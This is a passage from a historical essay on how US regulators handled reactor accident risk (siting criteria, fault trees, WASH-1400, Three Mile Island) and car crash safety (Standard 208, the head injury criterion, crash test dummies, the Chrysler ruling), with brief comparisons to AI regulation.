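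The AEC stated that these doses were not acceptable limits for the public. The 25 rem figure matched a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers, and the AEC used it only as a "reference value" for comparing sites. Two engineers who made the same assumptions would calculate the same distance, but they could not tell from it how often such an accident would happen or what would follow if the building failed.

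The AEC relied on *defence in depth*, placing several different safeguards between the fission products and the public so that a failure of the containment building would be unlikely to harm anyone. The barriers were the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed coolant system and, last, the containment building. Emergency systems could also flood or spray the fuel with water. An engineer can use this approach without knowing exactly how reliable each safeguard is, but it depends on the safeguards not all failing together.

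### The objection that siting numbers were premature

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) first proposed siting criteria for reactors in May 1959. According to *Reactor Site Criteria*, an AEC staff paper on the agency's second attempt at such criteria, most commenters opposed the idea. They argued that some of the limits would be arbitrary and that there was too little experimental evidence to support specific limits.

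The AEC's own safety advisers agreed. *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter of 22 October from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, called it "premature" to set quantitative limits, especially in federal regulations. The committee argued that nobody could confirm the numbers by experiment, so they would create "a false sense of positiveness". It also feared that official figures would discourage applicants from proposing better ideas and from staying alert to a site's faults after the AEC had approved it. It described the reasoning behind its own assumed release of fission products as "admittedly loose". It also rejected as premature others' suggestion to accept as much harm from reactors as from other industries, because it knew too little about the probability of accidents to make the comparison.

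An AEC commissioner asked for something clearer. In December, the committee's chairman, Silverman (1960), gave several numbers in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors*, including 25 rem for the whole body and 300 rem for the thyroid. He offered them as examples whose validity was "open to question" until someone carried out the data study that the committee had requested a year earlier. As far as the committee knew, nobody had begun the study. Two months later, the AEC put the 25 and 300 rem figures into its draft rule, and it kept them in the final rule.

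The replies to that draft, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) collected in *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), were divided. The safety advisers complained of "the folly of early regulation" of technical matters before the groundwork was done. Researchers at the University of Michigan Law School also thought precise rules undesirable at that stage, and doubted that anyone could identify a maximum believable accident as precisely as the AEC seemed to expect. Japanese companies feared that their government would copy the American distances, which would leave almost nowhere in Japan to build. GE, by then a leading reactor manufacturer, wanted the AEC to publish. It argued that standards take a long time to develop, that using imperfect ones would be the fastest way to improve them, and that the AEC should have to revise them at least every two years.

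This objection resembles Zoe Lofgren's complaint about California's AI bill, but the advisers drew a different conclusion. They wanted the AEC to keep regulating reactors without waiting for better science, judging each site individually and sending unfamiliar designs to isolated places. Precise numbers would have reduced the regulator's discretion, which helps explain why a manufacturer favoured them and the safety committee did not.

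The AEC compromised by publishing the numbers as an "interim guide" and stating that there was "insufficient experience" for detailed standards. It moved the worked example of the calculation into the separate paper by DiNunno and colleagues. It did not adopt GE's timetable for revision, and the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Factors to be considered when evaluating sites* still contained passages of the 1962 text in January 2025.

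### Building first and proving safety later

A company could also start building a reactor before anybody had shown that it would be safe to run. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this practice in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). In 1956 the AEC had granted a provisional construction permit for a fast breeder, a fairly new type of reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 miles from Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers had been, in the Court's words, "at best noncommittal" about the design. The AEC admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release.

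Three trade unions challenged the permit. An appeals court agreed that the AEC had to reach the same firm conclusion about safety before construction as before operation. On 12 June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. To allow construction, the AEC needed only enough information for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run safely at that place, and it could leave the definitive finding until the company applied to operate. Brennan reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve the remaining problems "perhaps in the very process of construction itself". The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC could not legally consider the company's investment when deciding whether to allow operation.

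William O. Douglas, in a dissent joined by Hugo Black, did not believe the AEC could ignore how much a company had already invested. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that cannot be used. He called the AEC's reading of the Act "a light-hearted approach" to the most dangerous process humans had ever conceived.

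The AEC had used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, so a defeat in court would have affected much more than one plant. The majority answered Douglas that the company still had to pass a stricter test. But Congress had not specified how a company should pass it, and the AEC would still be relying on barriers, an imagined accident and the judgement of its experts when it applied that test.

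### Estimates 20 trillion times apart

Reactor experts had wanted to know the probability of a disaster from the beginning. Teller's committee remarked in 1950 that a one-in-a-million chance would ease its fears. In 1953 the head of statistics at GE's Hanford works proposed a way to calculate the number. The proposal treated a disaster as the result of a series of small faults and mistakes, so analysts could study each one separately and then combine the results. GE gave up eight months later because its staff could not think of every path to failure and their failure records were in the wrong form. As Bartel describes it, the statisticians and the engineers did not know each other's fields.

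The first large public study of reactor accidents, known by its report number, WASH-740, was published in 1957. It estimated the consequences of an accident but relied on opinion for the probability. Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote it for the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, gives WASH-740's main result: if a reactor lost its coolant, and the emergency cooling and the containment both failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. DiNunno and colleagues quote a passage explaining that some experts refused to give a number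 because they thought a number for something so uncertain had no meaning.

Opponents of nuclear power often quoted WASH-740, and in 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, which it expected to be more reassuring. But newer reactors were larger and held more fission products, so the estimated consequences were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case. The AEC hoped to show that such an accident was very unlikely, and hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability. Using the few operating records available, the company concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could still mean two accidents a year. A second method, which combined failure records with judgement and diagrams of the plant's systems, put the yearly probability for each reactor between one in 10<sup>8</sup> and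 one in 10<sup>16</sup>. Across the two methods, the highest estimate was 20 trillion times the lowest. The regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

Neither method could have produced a reliable estimate of a very low accident rate. Showing from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that accidents happen less than once in a million reactor-years would take about three million reactor-years without an accident. The second method avoided that limit by calculating the rate from failures of the plant's individual parts, but it could not properly account for a single event that disabled several parts at once.

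### The melting core and the failed shutdown

In 1966 the AEC could no longer assume that the containment building would hold. While reviewing two large new reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, experts realized that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the building. They called this the "China syndrome", after a joke that the core would melt through the earth to China. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later coined the word "trans-science" for questions that scientists can ask but not answer. He recognized that reactor experts, who had been able to say that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant, now had to say that a terrible accident was possible but extremely unlikely.

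Some safety advisers wanted stronger and more varied barriers. GE proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt, and an AEC task force agreed. The AEC weakened its containment requirements, though not as much as GE wanted. A 1965 draft of its general design rules had required the containment building to survive even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 version required only a "substantial margin". The 1967 version also applied the *single-failure criterion* to more systems, so that no single fault could disable them. The AEC moved research money from studies of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. It was now relying on a low probability that emergency cooling would fail, but it still had no way to calculate that probability.

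In Britain, F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967 to make probability part of the rule. He plotted the size of a possible release of radioactive iodine against how often it might happen, and drew a line on the graph that no accident should cross. Farmer thought that people feared one large accident more than many small ones, so he drew the line so that a release ten times as large had to be more than ten times as rare. This line, known as the *Farmer curve*, set a clear target, but a regulator could apply it only with believable estimates of how likely accidents were.

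Estimates of the risk that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency differed widely. An emergency shutdown, or scram, stops a reactor quickly by inserting control rods. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, warned that a scram could fail after an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam system. Each reactor had such a disturbance about once a year. Epler estimated that scrams failed about once in 1,000 attempts, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failure a year. GE put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion.

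Epler's and GE's estimates differed mainly in how they treated shared causes. If two relays each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail together once in a million. With five such relays, the figure is one in 10<sup>15</sup>. But Epler had included faults that could disable every relay at once, such as an electrical fire. At a West German reactor, a manufacturing defect had disabled all the scram relays at once. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called GE's number "nonsense". American, Canadian and British experts gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

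During the argument, the AEC's staff wrote down informal goals for the first time. Under these goals, the probability of a major accident should be no more than one in a million, and the probability of any single route to it no more than one in ten million. As Wellock points out, nobody could verify these goals without generations of operating experience. Aviation regulators had the same difficulty with their numerical failure targets. The AEC and its successor took 15 years to settle the shutdown question.

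### How a fault tree works

The AEC's consultants urged it to learn the *fault tree*, a technique Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. An engineer starts with the failure to be avoided and works backwards through everything that could cause it. When several faults must happen together, the engineer joins them with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. When any one fault is enough, the engineer uses an OR gate and, if the probabilities are small, adds them.

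Suppose emergency water reaches a reactor through one valve and two pumps, and either pump alone is powerful enough. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts, and the valve sticks shut once in 5,000.

- Both pumps fail (AND): 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- The valve sticks: 0.0002
- No water arrives (OR): 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003

The system fails about three times in 10,000 attempts, and the valve causes more of those failures than the pumps do. Adding a second valve would therefore improve safety more than adding a third pump.

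Now suppose that one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps. This mistake happens once in 1,000 attempts, ten times as often as the double failure in the first calculation. The chance that no water arrives rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, although each pump is as reliable as before. An analyst who overlooks the shared mistake will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four.

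To turn this into a yearly risk, analysts combine it with an *event tree*, which begins with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the chance in any year of a break with no emergency water is 0.001 × 0.0013, a little over one in a million. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts repeat this calculation for every important mishap, add up the results and estimate the consequences of each.

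### Why the AEC finally attempted the calculation

Licensing had made the AEC interested in fault trees, but other pressures made it carry out a full assessment. In 1970 Mike Gravel, an Alaska senator and critic of nuclear testing, asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused and promised him a new study instead, to which it assigned a few people and about $200,000. They made no progress, according to Wellock, because the regulatory staff had dozens of licence applications to deal with.

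Meanwhile the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their projects. The AEC left the most severe accidents, known as Class 9, out of its environmental statements because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed it to support that claim with more than judgement. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland and ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards. Nixon then appointed commissioners from outside the nuclear establishment, who were more open to new methods. The Joint Committee was also losing control of nuclear policy to rivals in Congress. To regain the initiative, it asked the AEC in October 1971 for a separate report on its approach to safety, and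 in December the committee's staff pressed the regulators to proceed with the accident study.

In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on performance standards for emergency cooling, which it had relied on heavily after 1966. Critics doubted that the equipment would work as designed and accused the AEC of silencing a staff member who disagreed with its position. Even some members of the Joint Committee began to talk of breaking up the agency. Two months later, Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a much larger study.

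The case for crediting the licensing law with the calculation of accident risk is weak by the tests that the drug law largely passed. The dates fit, since fault trees did not exist in 1954 and the AEC later used them. But the AEC had licensed reactors for more than 15 years without a calculated accident probability, and no company had lost its licence for failing to provide one. Licensing work even delayed the first attempt at the new study. The basic technique came from a missile programme, and Farmer and GE were developing probabilistic methods for their own reasons.

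Environmental law more plausibly prompted the AEC's reactor safety study, because it made the agency defend in public a probability that it had never calculated. Even so, the EPA could not force the AEC to analyse Class 9 accidents, and much of the pressure was political. Licensing disputes did influence the study itself. Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran it day to day, hoped it would help settle problems such as failed shutdowns. His team also had to develop the missile engineers' technique much further before they could use it to describe a whole nuclear plant.

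### The Reactor Safety Study

"Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wrote. Many of the AEC's leaders wanted the study for public relations and expected it to overshadow WASH-740. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, feared that it would do the reverse, and for a year he resisted any estimate of deaths. He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious effects on health. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, and the figure was mostly judgement. The threat of a lawsuit had also forced the AEC to release the old update, so its alarming numbers would become public anyway.

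Nearly 60 people worked on the study, numbered WASH-1400. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the agency's blog, puts its cost at $3 million. The team studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They used event trees to lay out the possible accidents, fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, and models of weather, evacuation and radiation to estimate the harm. They published a draft in August 1974 and the final report in October 1975. By then Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new NRC.

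The results surprised Rasmussen. The draft put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the figure he had given the commissioners. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean a melted core roughly every 17 years. The team also found that most melts would do less harm than people had feared. Large pipe breaks, which the AEC had focused on since the 1950s, contributed less to the risk than small leaks, human error and faults with a shared cause. The AEC had commissioned the study largely to reassure the public, but the findings showed that the agency's safety rules gave too little attention to ordinary mishaps.

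The executive summary gave a more comforting impression. It compared reactor accidents with air crashes, earthquakes and other disasters, although the figures for air crashes came from long records and the figures for reactors came from uncertain calculations. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's last chairman, had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

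Congressman Morris Udall held hearings on the report in 1977 and asked the NRC for a new summary. The NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. In September 1978 they praised its logic and its use of fault trees, and recommended the method to regulators. They also concluded that the study had considerably understated the uncertainty in its results and had not dealt adequately with fires, earthquakes and human error. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. When one event like this can disable several safety systems at once, multiplying their separate failure probabilities can give a meaningless result.

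In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute figures. It did not reject the method, but newspapers reported that it had disowned the report. Tom Murley, who had helped plan the study, recalled a "chilling effect" on the staff.

### Three Mile Island and risk-informed licensing

On 28 March 1979, about two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its normal water pumps had stopped and the backup supply had failed. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps that the reactor needed. The accident combined a small leak with human error, two of the dangers that Rasmussen's team had emphasized.

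The team had not predicted this sequence. Surry had a different design, and its fault trees did not include operators who turned off pumps after misreading a meter. A single accident also cannot confirm a probability of one in 17,000. The accident did show that the study had focused attention on the right kind of accident and that the official worst case had not. The commissions that investigated Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing reviews, new designs and inspections.

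Researchers then worked on the gaps that Lewis's panel had identified, including earthquakes, fires and human error. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule on the complete loss of alternating-current power at a plant, a danger that Rasmussen's team had stressed. A 1990 study of five plants drew on 15 more years of data and found broadly similar results, with somewhat lower risks. It also covered earthquakes and floods. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, emergency power worked after the earthquake until a tsunami disabled it, and three reactor cores melted.

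In 1995 the NRC adopted a general policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed, and as a complement to defence in depth. Since 1998 it has had guidance on how a company can use a calculated risk to justify a change to a licensed plant, and in 2004 it added guidance on whether the calculation is good enough for that purpose. A 2012 proposal would have built the whole regulatory system around managing risk, but by 2016 the NRC had not acted on it.

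The change to risk calculation has been gradual. According to the NRC's account of its risk programmes, last revised in 2021, many of its requirements still come from the older approach of assuming certain accidents and relying on engineering judgement, and it cannot replace them quickly. Under the 1995 policy, a company with a favourable risk calculation must still obey those requirements until the NRC changes them.

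## The 1966 US motor vehicle safety law and the crash test dummy

By the mid-1960s about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads, whereas reactor regulators had almost no accidents to learn from. Safety campaigns had long concentrated on careless drivers. Some doctors and engineers, and the lawyer Ralph Nader in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, argued that a car's design often determined who survived a crash. They drew attention to the "second collision", when the people inside hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen. Manufacturers could make that collision less severe even if they could not stop drivers from crashing.

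According to a University of Delaware account, the House of Representatives passed its bill by 371 votes to none in August 1966, and President Johnson signed the final version on 9 September. The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* ordered the government to set safety standards for new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a real safety need and be "stated in objective terms". Practicable meant that the government had to consider cost and what engineers could achieve. The House committee explained that objective terms would let people measure whether a car complied, "without recourse to any subjective determination".

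Under the Act, manufacturers certified their own cars instead of submitting them for government approval. The government could then test the cars and, if they failed, seek a fine of up to $1,000 per car, with a limit of $400,000 for a related series of violations. Manufacturers therefore needed to know in advance what result the government would get.

Congress told the government to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the signing, and to base them on existing ones. Officials drew on the recommended practices of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body, and on the government's specifications for buying its own cars. These standards were in effect interim, because the Act called for new and revised ones a year later. The Act also ordered research into how vehicle design affected injuries. One of the first standards, number 208, only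 required seat belts in new cars, and nobody objected to it.

### What researchers knew about crash injuries

To set a standard for surviving a crash, regulators need to know how much force a body can take and how to measure that force in a test. Researchers had made some progress on the first. John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds to find out what a pilot could survive. On 10 December 1954 he reached 632 miles per hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds. His deceleration peaked at about 46 g, or 46 times the acceleration of gravity, although many doctors had assumed that 18 g would be fatal. He recovered, despite burst blood vessels in his eyes. But Stapp was a fit man in a tight harness, and his rides could not show what happens when an unbelted passenger's head hits a dashboard.

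At Wayne State University in Detroit, the engineer Herbert Lissner and the neurosurgeon Elliott Gurdjian had studied blows to the head since 1939. They and their colleagues fractured the skulls of cadavers and concussed anaesthetized animals. By the early 1960s they had combined the results into a curve that showed how long the head could withstand a given acceleration. It could tolerate a very high acceleration for a few thousandths of a second, but much less over a longer period.

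The curve was based on few measurements and a large assumption. The data for the shortest blows came from cadavers. Because a cadaver cannot be concussed, the researchers used skull fracture as a sign of brain injury, since patients with fractured skulls usually had concussion too. For the longest exposures, they relied on volunteers such as Stapp, who had not hit their heads.

Dummies already existed. Sierra Engineering had built one for the Air Force in 1949 to test ejection seats, and car companies later bought dummies from Sierra and a competitor. Engineers used them to compare designs within the same laboratory, so different laboratories did not need identical dummies for this work.

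### Standard 208 becomes an air bag rule

In July 1969 the government proposed to require air bags in new cars by January 1972 because few people wore seat belts. An air bag is a *passive restraint*, which protects people without any action on their part. *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit's appeal decision on the resulting rule, puts the use of lap belts at 20 to 30 per cent and of combined lap and shoulder belts at 1 to 5 per cent. Belts worked very well for those who wore them. A Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents found no deaths below 60 miles per hour among people wearing combined belts.

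The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which took over the programme in 1970, issued a final rule that November and a revised one in March 1971. Manufacturers could at first choose between several systems, including improved belts. From 15 August 1975, every seat had to have passive protection in all of the following tests:

- a head-on crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, and the same crash at angles of up to 30 degrees
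- a blow to the side from a barrier moving at 20 miles per hour
- a rollover at 30 miles per hour, during which no part of the dummy could leave the car

Whether the car passed would depend on readings from instruments in the dummy. The dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g, except for very brief peaks, and the load on each upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. The limit for the head was a score of 1,000 on a scale derived from the Wayne State curve.

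Charles Gadd, an engineer at General Motors (GM), had turned the curve into a formula in 1966. In 1972 NHTSA adopted a revised version, now called the *head injury criterion* (HIC):

HIC = the largest value of (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) × [ (1 / (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]<sup>2.5</sup>

Here a(t) is the head's acceleration in g, and t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub> are the start and end, in seconds, of any stretch of the crash. The integral runs from t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>2</sub>, so the square brackets contain the average acceleration over that stretch. A computer tries every possible stretch and keeps the highest score.

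Suppose a head decelerates at a constant 60 g for 36 milliseconds, which stops it from 47 miles per hour in 38 centimetres. Raising 60 to the power of 2.5 gives about 27,885, and multiplying by 0.036 gives a score of about 1,004, so the car just fails. If the head stops from the same speed in half that distance, it decelerates at 120 g for 18 milliseconds and the score rises to about 2,840. The power of 2.5 makes a hard, short stop count for much more than a gentle, long one, which favours devices like the air bag that spread the stop over a greater distance.

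In 1985 Priya Prasad of Ford and Harold Mertz of GM estimated that about one adult in six would suffer a life-threatening brain injury at a score of 1,000, so that score does not divide safe blows from dangerous ones. NHTSA has also changed the calculation. In 1986 it limited the stretch of time covered to 36 milliseconds, and in 2000 it shortened this to 15 milliseconds and lowered the maximum score to 700. The 60 g blow scores only about 418 under the later rule, well below the limit. Laboratories using the same formula get the same score from the same recording, but regulators still have to judge what score is acceptable.

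The recording depended on the dummy, for which NHTSA relied on SAE Recommended Practice J963. It required a head "geometrically similar to the human head", with space for instruments and a pliable covering, but did not specify how thick or soft the covering should be. NHTSA knew that dummies built to J963 might not give fully reproducible results, but chose it because it could find nothing more complete.

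### The Chrysler ruling

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers asked the Sixth Circuit to overturn the standard. The same appeals court had ruled on Panalba two years earlier. GM did not join them. It was developing its own air bag and had sent NHTSA suggestions for fixing the dummy.

The companies first argued that NHTSA could require only devices that already existed. Judge John Peck, writing for the majority in December 1972, rejected that argument. Congress had turned down an industry amendment that would have tied standards to the manufacturers' pace of innovation, and Peck reasoned that an agency limited to existing devices could never make companies improve. NHTSA could therefore issue a technology-forcing rule, provided it did not require the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. The majority also found the air bag advanced enough for the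 standard to be practicable, and left the choice between air bags and belts to NHTSA.

The companies won because of how the court defined "objective". Peck held that a test was objective only if it produced identical results under identical conditions, followed a rational procedure and relied on instruments rather than opinions. He took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that supported the air bag rule in court. The group had criticized the J963 dummy in its comments to NHTSA, warning that a buyer would have to hire an engineer to complete the design.

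The Sixth Circuit found at least three faults in the dummy's specification. The neck could be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The chest stiffness test allowed so much variation that two acceptable dummies could record very different decelerations. The head was described so loosely that its instrument readings could also vary. The same car might therefore pass in the manufacturer's laboratory and fail in the government's.

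Few experts had defended J963 as a legal standard. The SAE's own dummy subcommittee had said in May 1971 that the document described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. A government laboratory and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had each asked for a fuller specification. NHTSA answered that it would publish one later. It promised that until then it would not penalize a company whose own tests were sound if differences between dummies explained why the agency's results disagreed with the company's. Peck called this assurance "illusory", because officials would have to judge whether the dummies had caused the disagreement.

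He concluded that manufacturers could be told to invent a safety device but could not "simultaneously be required to develop a testing device" for it. The court struck out the J963 dummy, ordered NHTSA to write an objective specification, and postponed the passive restraint deadline until a reasonable time after NHTSA had done so. The European Union has since made a similar choice, delaying some of its AI rules while it waits for technical standards.

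The Center for Auto Safety complained that this let "the tail wag the dog". Peck answered that the group had misunderstood. He said the performance standard, including its test, was the fixed requirement, and each manufacturer could choose how to meet it.

The companies had said the dummy was not a good model of a human being, but the majority did not decide the point. Peck saw no need to consider it once he had found the results unreliable. NHTSA could therefore satisfy the ruling with a dummy that gave the same reading everywhere, even if that reading was a poor guide to injury.

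### Judge Miller's dissent

Judge William Miller agreed that NHTSA could force manufacturers to develop air bags, but he would have upheld the whole standard. He feared that the ruling would indefinitely delay a device that was likely to save many lives.

Miller first argued from the text of the Act, which lists "motor vehicle safety standards" separately from "methods for inspecting and testing" whether cars comply with them, and requires only the standards to be objective. He read the injury limits as the standard and the dummy as a method of checking compliance. He considered a limit of 60 g objective because somebody could measure it. He thought Peck's wider definition would rule out even the rollover test, since an observer judged by eye whether the dummy had stayed in the car. The majority replied in a footnote that simple observation was acceptable if it left no room for disagreement.

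The majority had used the rejection of the industry amendment to show that manufacturers could be made to invent air bags. Miller argued that it proved the same for dummies, because the amendment would also have required test methods to be available, or obtainable in a reasonable time. "New testing procedures progress only as they are needed by advancing technology," he wrote, so he thought it backward to require a complete test before the device existed. In his view, NHTSA's only duty was to publish the full specification a reasonable time before the deadline.

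The argument from the amendment is strong, but it is harder to accept Miller's view that compliance tests were not meant to help companies during development. An engineer who tunes an air bag to protect a stiff-necked dummy may have to start again when the government chooses a flexible one. Peck did more than wait for the science. He required NHTSA, rather than the companies, to produce a test method, and he gave the agency a reason to hurry by making its air bag rule depend on the result.

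### A dummy that other laboratories could build

NHTSA published a new dummy specification on 1 August 1973, about eight months after the ruling. Its statement of purpose, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Anthropomorphic Test Devices*, calls for instruments that give "repetitive and correlative results under similar test conditions" and that reflect how well a vehicle protects human beings, the question the court had left open.

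The dummy was GM's Hybrid II. GM had combined parts of two commercial dummies into one and then improved it, partly to meet the needs of Standard 208. Detailed drawings and calibration tests specified the properties that J963 had left vague. A laboratory could, for example, swing the head and neck in a set way and discard any neck that bent too much or too little.

GM developed the Hybrid III, with a more lifelike neck and chest, in the mid-1970s. NHTSA accepted it as an alternative in 1986 after GM petitioned, and it became the only dummy for Standard 208 in September 1997, according to a later NHTSA notice. The online federal code (eCFR) still lists a GM drawing package from May 1978 among the dummy's specification documents. A regulated company thus designed the government's measuring instrument. The published drawings limit this conflict of interest, because competitors and officials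 can build the same dummy and check GM's work.

The law deserves more credit here than it did for the calculation of reactor risk. Dummies existed before 1966, but none was specified precisely enough for two laboratories to get matching results. A court order connects the law to the specification that followed. The Act contributed much less to knowledge of what the body can withstand, most of which came from Air Force and university research that began earlier. GM might also have improved its dummies without the air bag rule, though it would have had little reason to make them a common standard.

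Work on repeatability is still unfinished. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) changed the chest jacket and spine box of a smaller Hybrid III, partly because jackets from different suppliers did not match.

Regulators could also compare dummy tests with real crashes. The Act ordered the collection of crash data, and since 1975 NHTSA has counted every fatal crash on public roads in what is now the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. Other programmes send investigators to a sample of crashes to measure the damage and record the injuries, or study individual patients in depth. Regulators can use these records to identify cars that do well in the laboratory but badly on the road.

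### The long delay to the air bag

Air bags spread slowly even after a usable dummy was available. Many 1974 cars instead had an *ignition interlock*, an option under Standard 208 that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it. GM sold about 10,000 cars with air bags between 1974 and 1976 and then stopped offering them.

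Successive governments kept changing the rule. In 1976 President Ford's transportation secretary chose a trial programme instead of a requirement. President Carter's secretary restored the requirement in 1977, with deadlines in the early 1980s, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that NHTSA had not adequately justified the cancellation, in particular because it had not considered a rule requiring air bags. In 1984 the government again required passive restraints, starting with some 1987 models, but manufacturers could use automatic belts instead of air bags. In 1991 Congress specifically required air bags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

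That was about 26 years after the first proposed deadline. The lack of a dummy explains only a small part of the delay, because the 1973 specification was available for nearly all of it. Miller was right to expect a long delay, but its main causes were political resistance, cost and public anger over the interlock.

### Lives saved, and Peltzman's objection

US road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2010. The decline alone proves little about the standards, because better roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving all contributed, and the rate had been falling over the long run before the Act.

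In a 2015 report, Charles Kahane of NHTSA estimated that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts and about 43,000 through frontal air bags. To isolate the effect of each device, he compared crashes with and without it, estimated how much it reduced the risk of death, and then used crash records to calculate how many more people would have died without it. The total is more than the 1966 Act achieved on its own, because it includes equipment that companies fitted before any standard required it and depends on state laws, from 1984 onwards, that made people wear their belts.

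Sam Peltzman, the economist who had criticized the drug efficacy rule, made a more basic objection in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1975. If a car protects its driver better, a crash harms the driver less, so the driver may go faster or pay less attention. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required equipment. Peltzman used death rates from 1947 to 1965 and data on income, alcohol use, the share of young drivers and other factors to predict the death rate after 1965 without the law. The actual rate up to 1972 was close to his prediction, and he concluded that drivers had offset virtually the whole gain. His figures over time also suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians had died, as his theory would predict.

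This method shares a weakness with his study of new drugs, because any other change after 1965 can look like an effect of the law. A national total is also a poor way to find the effect of the new equipment, because many cars on the road in 1972 were built before the standards and few people wore the belts in the newer ones.

The injury researcher Leon Robertson later used the new federal crash records to compare cars by model year. He estimated in 1981 that federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978, and he did not find the rise in pedestrian deaths that Peltzman's theory implied. In 1984, Robert Crandall and John Graham reported some signs that drivers took more risks, but the effect was too small to cancel the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state belt laws in 2003 and found no significant evidence of riskier driving, although belts saved fewer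 lives than NHTSA had assumed. These studies count against Peltzman's claim that riskier driving completely offset the benefit, but a partial offset remains possible, and Kahane's calculation does not account for one.

### People the dummies do not represent

For decades NHTSA's frontal test used a dummy the size of an average man, and manufacturers designed air bags to protect a man of that size even if he was not wearing a belt. These air bags had to inflate so forcefully that they could kill a child or a short driver sitting close to them. The required test did not measure this danger, and cars that posed it passed. Air bags caused about 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, mostly in vehicles built before 1998.

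NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) added a small female Hybrid III dummy to the federal specifications. The dummy represents a fifth-percentile woman, so about 95 per cent of women are larger. According to NHTSA's *THOR 5TH Overview*, engineers developed it more than 35 years ago, mainly by scaling down data from males.

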